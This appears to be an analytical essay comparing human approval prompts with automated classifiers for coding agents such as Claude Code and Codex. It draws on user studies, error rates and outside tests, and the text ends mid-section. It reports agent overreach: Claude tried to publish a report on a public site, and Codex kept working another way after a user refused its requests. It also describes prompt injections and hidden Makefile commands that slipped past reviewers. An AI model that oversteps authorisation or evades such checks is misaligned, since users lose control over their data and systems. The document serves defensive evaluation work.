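OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. By default it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking, and needs permission only to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone.

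### What users do with the requests

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company doesn't explain the increase, which could come from growing fatigue, better-behaved models, or some users switching to auto mode.

Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval request. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits nearly everything, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. About 62% of users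 had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approval checks turned off.

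These settings are the best evidence that the requests are a burden, because people made the effort to turn them off. They also change the baseline for judging the classifier. Nobody was reviewing anything in the quarter of sessions that started with the checks bypassed, so even a classifier with a mediocre catch rate would have been an improvement.

The approval rate is much weaker evidence, because careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly everything when nearly all requests are harmless. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But if 1 request in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and nobody takes that as a sign of carelessness. Telling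 careful reviewers from careless ones requires testing them with requests that should be refused.

### One dangerous command for each tester

In a coding study, Anthropic measured how many of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, would approve a dangerous command. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

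Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and testers alone stopped 6. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
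| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows show that people caught few of the commands the classifier missed. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands, but would have refused about 16 if they had been as alert to them as to the rest. Having both the classifier and a person check every command, with either able to stop it, would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have interrupted people for every request.

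Anthropic also found that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each tester met only one dangerous command and the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more requests, so the late group may have contained more of them. Random timing of the dangerous command would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say how the timing was set.

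Even early in the session, 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, so fatigue also can't explain most of the failure. The testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests in their own work, or they may not have understood the command.

The testers may have had little reason to care, since they had no files of their own to lose. Herley would therefore have predicted a low catch rate in this experiment even if people guard their own work well. But the study may also have made testers look better than real users, because they knew they were being evaluated and because an agent's real mistakes often look more like ordinary work than a clearly dangerous command does. The study could therefore understate or overstate how well real users do, by an unknown amount, but people working on their own projects would need a catch rate more than six times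 that of these testers to match the classifier.

The classifier's 89% needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since it says auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping. Both scores depend heavily on which commands the study used, and Anthropic didn't list them or say who chose them in the announcement. Another researcher could repeat the human half of the study with other commands and testers who stand to lose money, but nobody appears to have done so. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, accepted the conclusion about people because he considers confirmation fatigue real. But he noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

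### Serious harm in flagged sessions

For its other comparison, Anthropic took real work sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

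These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the base rate of harm in either mode or show which mode had the higher rate. If each mode had a million sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions but 5,000 of the auto mode sessions, the percentages Anthropic reports would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 120 auto mode sessions. Comparing the modes would require the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each, and Anthropic gives neither.

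The users and their tasks may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7. Manual sessions could then show more serious harm even if the human reviewers were excellent.

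It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions anyone reviewed. A user with a rule allowing all Python commands never sees a request for one, and auto mode sets such rules aside. If this explains part of the gap, that part shows that broad rules are dangerous and is little evidence of how well people read the requests they do receive. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's case but adds little evidence to the experiment.

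### How the classifier decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, apart from the very broad ones that auto mode drops. It then lets through most actions that only read and most file edits inside the working folder, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and undo such edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

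The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's March account, the company removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them, a method called prompt injection. The drawback is that if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

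The classifier checks each action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. The block list includes mass deletion of stored files, sending private data outside the company and switching off security logs. Authorisation has to be specific. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent prepares to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

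When Claude Code blocks an action in auto mode, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task instead of asking the user. Claude Code goes back to asking after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. Users can also write rules that make Claude Code ask every time an action matches. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

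### Error rates in the March account

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates that action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
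| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user allowed. The extra step removes about 95% of the false positives but makes the classifier miss more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

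In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier was probably less likely to make this mistake in the tester study, because the study inserted the commands and the testers hadn't asked for them. The 89% figure may therefore be too high for an agent that strays a little beyond a vague instruction.

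Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier still has Axelsson's problem. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier stops 83. It also blocks about 4,000 harmless actions, so only about 1 in 50 of its blocks is correct. A person who received those alarms would soon stop reading them. Claude receives them instead, and according to Anthropic a false positive leads to a single retry. The classifier's main advantage is that its mistakes take up a computer's time rather than a person's attention.

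The same arithmetic casts doubt on one customer story in the August announcement. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is effective. At the March error rate, false positives alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if the classifier checked about 26 actions per session.

In March, Anthropic described the change to a classifier as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise turn the checks off. By August it claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. The tester study supports this stronger claim because it used an actual sample of people instead of an imagined careful reviewer.

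### Tests by outsiders

The classifier did much worse in its first independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while attempting these tasks. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

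Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command for cleaning up old files wasn't available, agents often edited the project's records directly and got the same result. But among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues say that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. A human reviewer would also have struggled with some of these tasks, and the test had no human reviewers for comparison. The test predates the changes Anthropic made over the summer. Still, vague instructions are common in real work, and the results agree with Anthropic's account of where the classifier goes wrong.

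A harder problem is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the folder called the Makefile. In one folder it removes only the temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its whole history. Anyone who judges the command by its text has to give the same answer in both cases.

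Wu and colleagues tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode, on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool whose hidden code destroyed a protected file. The systems allowed harm in 35% to 94% of these tasks. On 682 other tasks, not all of which depended on hidden code, they allowed harm in 15% to 21%. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, gives a language model a summary of what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. It allowed harm in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden code and 6.7% of the others.

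The comparison is a limited test of Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival, ran each task once, and replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI. But their main objection applies to any model, and equally to people, because neither can find information in a text that doesn't contain it. A user who sees "make clean && make" in an approval request would have to open the Makefile to know whether to agree, which takes much longer than reading the request. Willison raised a similar case, in which a malicious package instructs the agent to fetch some files with a harmless-looking command before running the tests. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and concluded that agents shouldn't have access to data or tools that could do serious damage.

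Researchers also have trouble testing auto mode on its own because Anthropic hasn't released its source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defenses, had to measure it inside Claude Code. Auto mode allowed every action in the test when the instruction was in the user's own message. This fits the design, which treats a user's explicit request as authorisation, but the classifier may therefore give little protection to a person who asks for something unwise.

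Anthropic paid for two further evaluations. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic the ones that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen set is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples.

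The other evaluation is weaker evidence about the classifier than its headline result suggests. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with all the checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

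### Automatic review in Codex

Trajectory Labs found a much larger effect in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Anthropic, which also commissioned this test, notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

OpenAI introduced this feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It keeps the sandbox and sends requests to act outside the sandbox to a separate agent, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the sandbox handled 93% without review by a person or an agent. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people faced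 3 interruptions instead of 720.

To measure the reviewer's convenience, OpenAI checked how often it approved real requests that users had approved. The rate was 99.1%, so the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but this doesn't show that the approvals were right. If users approve requests without reading them, a reviewer that agrees with them may be repeating their mistakes.

OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure dropped to 90.2% when OpenAI added injections that destroyed or altered data. OpenAI says this was mostly because the reviewer didn't rate the added cases as serious enough to refuse. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real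 sessions. OpenAI's account shows that automatic review removes nearly all the interruptions. It doesn't show that the reviewer catches more dangerous actions than users did, because OpenAI has no equivalent of the tester study.

OpenAI acknowledges that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. Outsiders can check some of the design because OpenAI published the code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that Codex refuses a request if the reviewer takes too long or returns a garbled answer.

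### Who still has to answer requests

Codex uses automatic review only if the user selects it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a setting, and *AuthorityLens* (2026), which examined Codex in August, lists it as "Approve for me", between "Ask for approval" and "Full Access".

Claude Code users now have to opt for manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another mode. Anthropic left it optional for large organisations at first so that their administrators could review the change, but current versions start in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which isn't an Anthropic publication, found the same on 12 November. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most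 of its Claude apps for individuals and teams, which extends automatic review to people who don't write code.

On several plans, Anthropic has stopped charging users for the extra computing that the classifier needs, so it pays for each check itself, unlike most issuers of prompts.

Manual approval remains the default for organisations with special settings for US health data, and for scripts and other programs that run Claude Code. There may be no one to answer a request from a script, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or supplied another way to approve it.

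## The case for keeping some approval requests

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of the single actions the agent asks about, but they reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic uses this difference to argue against approval requests, but the same difference can also be used to defend them, because it suggests that people pay attention when a request is worth their time. If so, the cost-benefit rule is a reason to drop frequent, uninformative requests but keep a few well-chosen ones.

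The contrast is weaker evidence of attention than it seems, because plans may be wrong more often. Suppose users notice 60% of the plans and actions that aren't what they want, and never refuse one that is. If 65% of plans and 5% of single actions are wrong, users will reject 39% of plans and 3% of actions while taking equal care over both. Plans probably are wrong more often. A user may dislike the design, or realize on reading the plan that the instructions left something out, but rarely has a reason to refuse a request to run tests. To compare how carefully users check each, a researcher would have to put the same dangerous step into a plan and into a single request. Anthropic's tester study tested only single requests this way.

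### What users correct

Records of real work show that users often interrupt coding agents or push back on what they do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers chose to log and publish them. The researchers first released the data in April 2026 and updated their results in September. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after another 45.7%, for a total of about half. A language model labelled the pushback, which includes corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work.

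Most of this is feedback on finished work, so it is weak evidence of whether users would stop a dangerous command. But users do sometimes stop an action. One user asked for a change to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands instead, interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

Users were especially likely to interrupt when the agent had just finished a plan. The call that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these interruptions are probably just refusals of the plan, because the agent stops there and waits for an answer. A rough calculation supports this. If Claude Code accounts for 69% of the prompts, as it does of the sessions, users interrupted it about 7,100 times, including about 1,050 at the end of a plan. That is around a third of the 2,966 plans in the data,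 close to Anthropic's 39%. Baumann and colleagues interpret these interruptions as users redirecting the agent before it edits any code.

The developers in this dataset were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own repository. The dataset may also leave out sessions in which the user threw away all the agent's work, so the true rate of pushback could be higher.

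Developers also say they step in mostly because of the agent's direction. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They discarded 380 other submissions, many of them suspiciously fast or duplicated. In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, although such commands may simply be rarer than the other problems.

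Users therefore seem to contribute most by knowing what they want. Anthropic's classifier is weakest here, often misjudging what the user has agreed to. It would make sense for a model to look for dangerous actions and for the user to confirm the purpose of the work.

### How carefully people say they approve

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

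Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure people or halt operations, also reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that some of these developers may watch the agent work and interrupt it instead of studying each request.

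Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

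In principle, then, people focus their attention where they should under the rule. The two surveys are consistent, because someone can check deletions more carefully than other requests and still not check them very carefully. Both rely on self-reports, however, and neither measures how many harmful actions people catch. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without reading it closely can also be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

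The proposals for better requests are meant to get more benefit from this limited attention. Each changes a different term in the rule that checking is worthwhile when p × e × H > c + w.

| Proposal | Example | Effect on the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask only about risky actions | Ask when a command would reach outside the project folder | Raises p and H |
| Show effects | List the files a command would delete | Raises e |
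| Approve a plan once | Agree on the steps before work starts | Lowers c for the whole task |
| Allow undo | Keep a copy from which the user can restore the files | Lowers H, so fewer requests are needed |

### Asking only about risky actions

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter picks out 1% of all actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. A user then gets 100 requests per 10,000 actions instead of 10,000, and the chance that a request is for a harmful action rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 125. If the filter also selects for actions that could do serious damage, H rises too. The remaining 20% of harmful actions go ahead without a request.

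Practitioners' preferences suggest which approval requests to keep. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. A request is useless if the answer is always yes or always no, so a rule can handle both extremes. Deletion falls in between, since 69% were less willing to allow it but only 23% ruled it out. Wu and colleagues propose the same three levels, in which low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and some are forbidden.

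Some of this was already in use by April 2026, when Wang and colleagues completed their survey of 21 agent systems. Codex's sandbox works this way, and Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. Wang and colleagues found no deployed system that estimated the risk of each action and asked for approval only when the risk passed a threshold. However, they list Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, as asking about high-risk actions. The best published result for such a design is from RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while completing 2% fewer tasks.

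Asking users to write the rules may work badly. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to make those decisions during the work. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review them, and people approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

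Showing users fewer requests also doesn't guarantee that they will answer them better. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If users in the example refused the same share of the harmful actions that the filter picks out, which are 80% of the total, they would stop 13.6% of all harmful actions. That equals the testers' overall catch rate when they saw every request, so filtering would reduce the reading by 99% without preventing any more harm.

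Those who favor automation can add that a model that can identify risky actions can usually block them itself. That leaves approval requests for cases where the right answer depends on what the user wants. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for what to do next. The user was probably better placed than any classifier to decide where else the report could go.

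### Showing what an action will do

Users need better information to catch more bad requests. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval requests in deployed systems show the raw command or less, and some ask for permission with no context. The most informative displays accompany less common requests. Claude Code shows a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text before it edits a file, and Devin, another coding agent, shows one when it submits finished work. A command such as "make clean && make" has no such preview, although it can destroy far more than an edit.

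Some indirect evidence suggests that previews help. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. But people who read comparisons may be more careful in general, so Wu and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether previews improve decisions or only increase confidence.

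A preview also has to be short. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A longer request would raise c and might lower e. "This deletes 212 files, and 40 of them have no backup" takes a few seconds to read and gives the user something to object to. Producing that sentence can be harder, since the software must work out the effects or try the command in a disposable copy of the project. It can't try out a payment or an email this way.

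Better information doesn't necessarily favor human review, because a model can use it too, as in the Caper system. Anthropic now shows its classifier which changes a user hasn't saved to the project's history before the agent runs a command that could discard them. Previews would help a person review requests, but they might help the classifier just as much, and using the classifier would still take none of the user's time.

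### Approving the plan once

If a task produces 40 requests and each takes 10 seconds to read, the user spends nearly seven minutes on them. Reading a 90-second plan takes less than a quarter of that time, and the user does it before starting other work. Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when it has finished the code. ACE, a research system, asks the user to approve an abstract plan instead of each step.

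Plan approval can catch a misunderstanding before the agent has built anything on it, but it is much less likely to catch a harmful step the agent adds later. In Anthropic's incident, the plan would have been to upload the report to the internal drive, and any reviewer would have approved it. The agent turned to the public site only after that upload failed. Plan approval takes less effort, but it would catch almost none of the harm that arises this way.

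Agents could close some of the gap by stopping for approval at a few points during the work. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when one early error may have spoiled the rest. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

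An approved plan could also help an automatic reviewer, because it is a more precise record of what the user has agreed to than a phrase like "clean up the PR". In Anthropic's March design, the classifier doesn't see the agent's own words, so approved plans would have to be an exception. Plan approval and the classifier would then each make up for the other's weaknesses, because the person would check the aim and the classifier would check the steps.

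### Undo instead of review

Undo makes mistakes quicker to fix, which removes the reason for many requests. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that would take ten hours to recreate, but a saved copy restores it in five minutes. H falls from 36,000 seconds to 300. If each check takes 13 seconds and catches half of mistakes, as in the earlier example, checking deletions without a saved copy is worthwhile when more than about 1 in 1,400 is a mistake. With the copy, that threshold rises to about 1 in 12.

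To be able to undo mistakes, one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed kept backups and used Git, a program that records every version of a project. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, developers mentioned limiting or reversing damage in 19% of the 175 usable answers. They more often wanted more reliable work (66%), a way to see what the agent was doing (35%) or a way to set limits on it (34%).

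Damage can be undone only if someone notices it and an earlier copy survives. A wrong figure in a database may mislead people for months before anyone looks for an older version, and an agent with broad access could delete the backups as well. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password or customer list.

Salerno and colleagues propose that a request should state whether the user can reverse the action and how, and that irreversible actions should get a stronger warning or a second confirmation. Nobody has tested whether this improves decisions. Anthropic is stricter about one irreversible harm, sending code or secrets outside. It designed auto mode's classifier never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

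### Authority over one's own affairs

The arguments so far treat approval as a way to catch errors, so they would lose their force if a classifier caught more errors than people did. One reason for asking that doesn't depend on how many errors people catch is that some decisions belong to the user. If an agent is about to send a message in someone's name, that person may reasonably want to decide whether it goes out, even if a model would make the same choice.

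Wang and colleagues argue that an action is safe only if it matches what the user wants, and that only the user can say what that is, so a better model doesn't help if the instruction leaves out the relevant fact. They cite a study of programming tasks with incomplete instructions, in which letting the agent ask questions improved its success rate by up to 74%. They also argue that an attack that works on one model may work on the model guarding it.

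They support this with a count of what companies had adopted. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let people write rules. None used intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's request without involving the user. The count of zero was already doubtful in April 2026, because Anthropic had described a very similar check in auto mode the month before. Now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, industry practice is no longer good evidence that human approval is indispensable. The argument about missing information still holds, but it supports asking users what they want, which may take only one question per task.

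People can also exercise authority without approving each action. A client decides what an accountant may do but doesn't sign every entry. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted to decide exactly what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Others want to be asked, and 22% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents refused blanket permission. Letting each user choose whether to be asked respects both groups.

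Predicting users' answers is a poorer substitute. Wang and colleagues mention a system that predicted people's decisions about access to their data with 85% accuracy. In Claude Code, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 97% of the time, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a system's predictions reflect what users want. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. In that case, a system trained on those approvals would reproduce the user's habits rather than do what the user wants.

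For users to have authority over an agent, their refusals must also take effect. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. Looking for another method is often helpful, but a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that it shouldn't obtain the password at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Automatic reviewers need to make the same distinction, since agents also look for another method after a classifier blocks them.

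### Accountability

Someone has to answer for what an agent does, and a recorded approval identifies a person who agreed to it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved such code because rewriting it would take too long.

These answers also show why a click is a weak basis for accountability. Someone who approves dozens of commands without understanding them takes the blame but has little control. A log of the agent's actions would give a fuller account of what happened, and responsibility could rest with whoever chose the agent's permissions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted such a lasting record, while only 20% of Wu and colleagues' developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. But a log can't stop an irreversible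 action. When one person must answer for such an action, a single request they have time to examine gives them a real chance to refuse.

### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

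The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

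Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Supporters of automation can therefore argue that a company could meet the duty with an automatic reviewer, a good log, and a trained person who can step in. They can also argue that approving nearly everything by reflex is an example of the overreliance the article warns about. But the article does require specific approval when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers reserved this requirement for a narrow type of decision in which a mistake could lead the police to stop or arrest the wrong person.

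## How often an action must be harmful for a review to pay

Supporters and critics of approval requests can agree on a rule for when checking is worthwhile and still disagree about what to do, because they put different numbers into it. Under this rule, reading every request is worthwhile if the share of actions that are harmful exceeds the break-even rate, (c + w) ÷ (e × H). In the first calculation below, only the catch rate comes from a study.

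| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the user's time | $60 an hour | Assumed |
| Length of a review | 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Cost of needless refusals (w) | $0 | Assumed |
| Loss from a harmful action (H) | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Catch rate (e) | 13.6% | Anthropic's tester study |

Ten seconds of the user's time costs 17 cents. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing saves an average of $136 for each harmful action the agent attempts, so it pays for itself if at least about 1 action in 800 is harmful. Late in a session, when the testers caught only about 5%, the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 300.

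Anthropic says approval requests leave developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions to make each day. At 100 requests a day, also an assumption, reading them takes 17 minutes. Reading them pays if, at least once every eight working days, the agent attempts something that would cost $1,000. The reading takes 83 minutes over a five-day week, about 7% of the 20 hours that Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends in the tool each week.

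### What a person adds after a classifier

A person who reviews actions alongside a classifier prevents extra harm only by stopping actions that the classifier would have allowed. In the tester study, people did this for 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which raised the catch rate by 0.57 percentage points. If a harmful action causes a $1,000 loss, the review saves an average of $5.70 per harmful action. Reading each request still costs 17 cents, so the review breaks even when about 1 in 34 actions is harmful.

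| Reviewer | Catch rate | Break-even for a $1,000 loss | Break-even for a $100,000 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Tester, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tester added to a classifier | 0.57% | 1 in 34 | 1 in 3,400 |

Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. A count of six is consistent with a true average of about 2 to 13 per 1,053 commands, so the break-even rate for a $1,000 loss could be anywhere from 1 in 13 to 1 in 74. Even 1 in 74 is about eleven times the break-even rate for a person reviewing without a classifier.

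The study may also understate how much a user helps in real work, where many of the classifier's mistakes are about what the user has agreed to. But the user can correct these mistakes only by reading the request.

### The catch rate of a careful review

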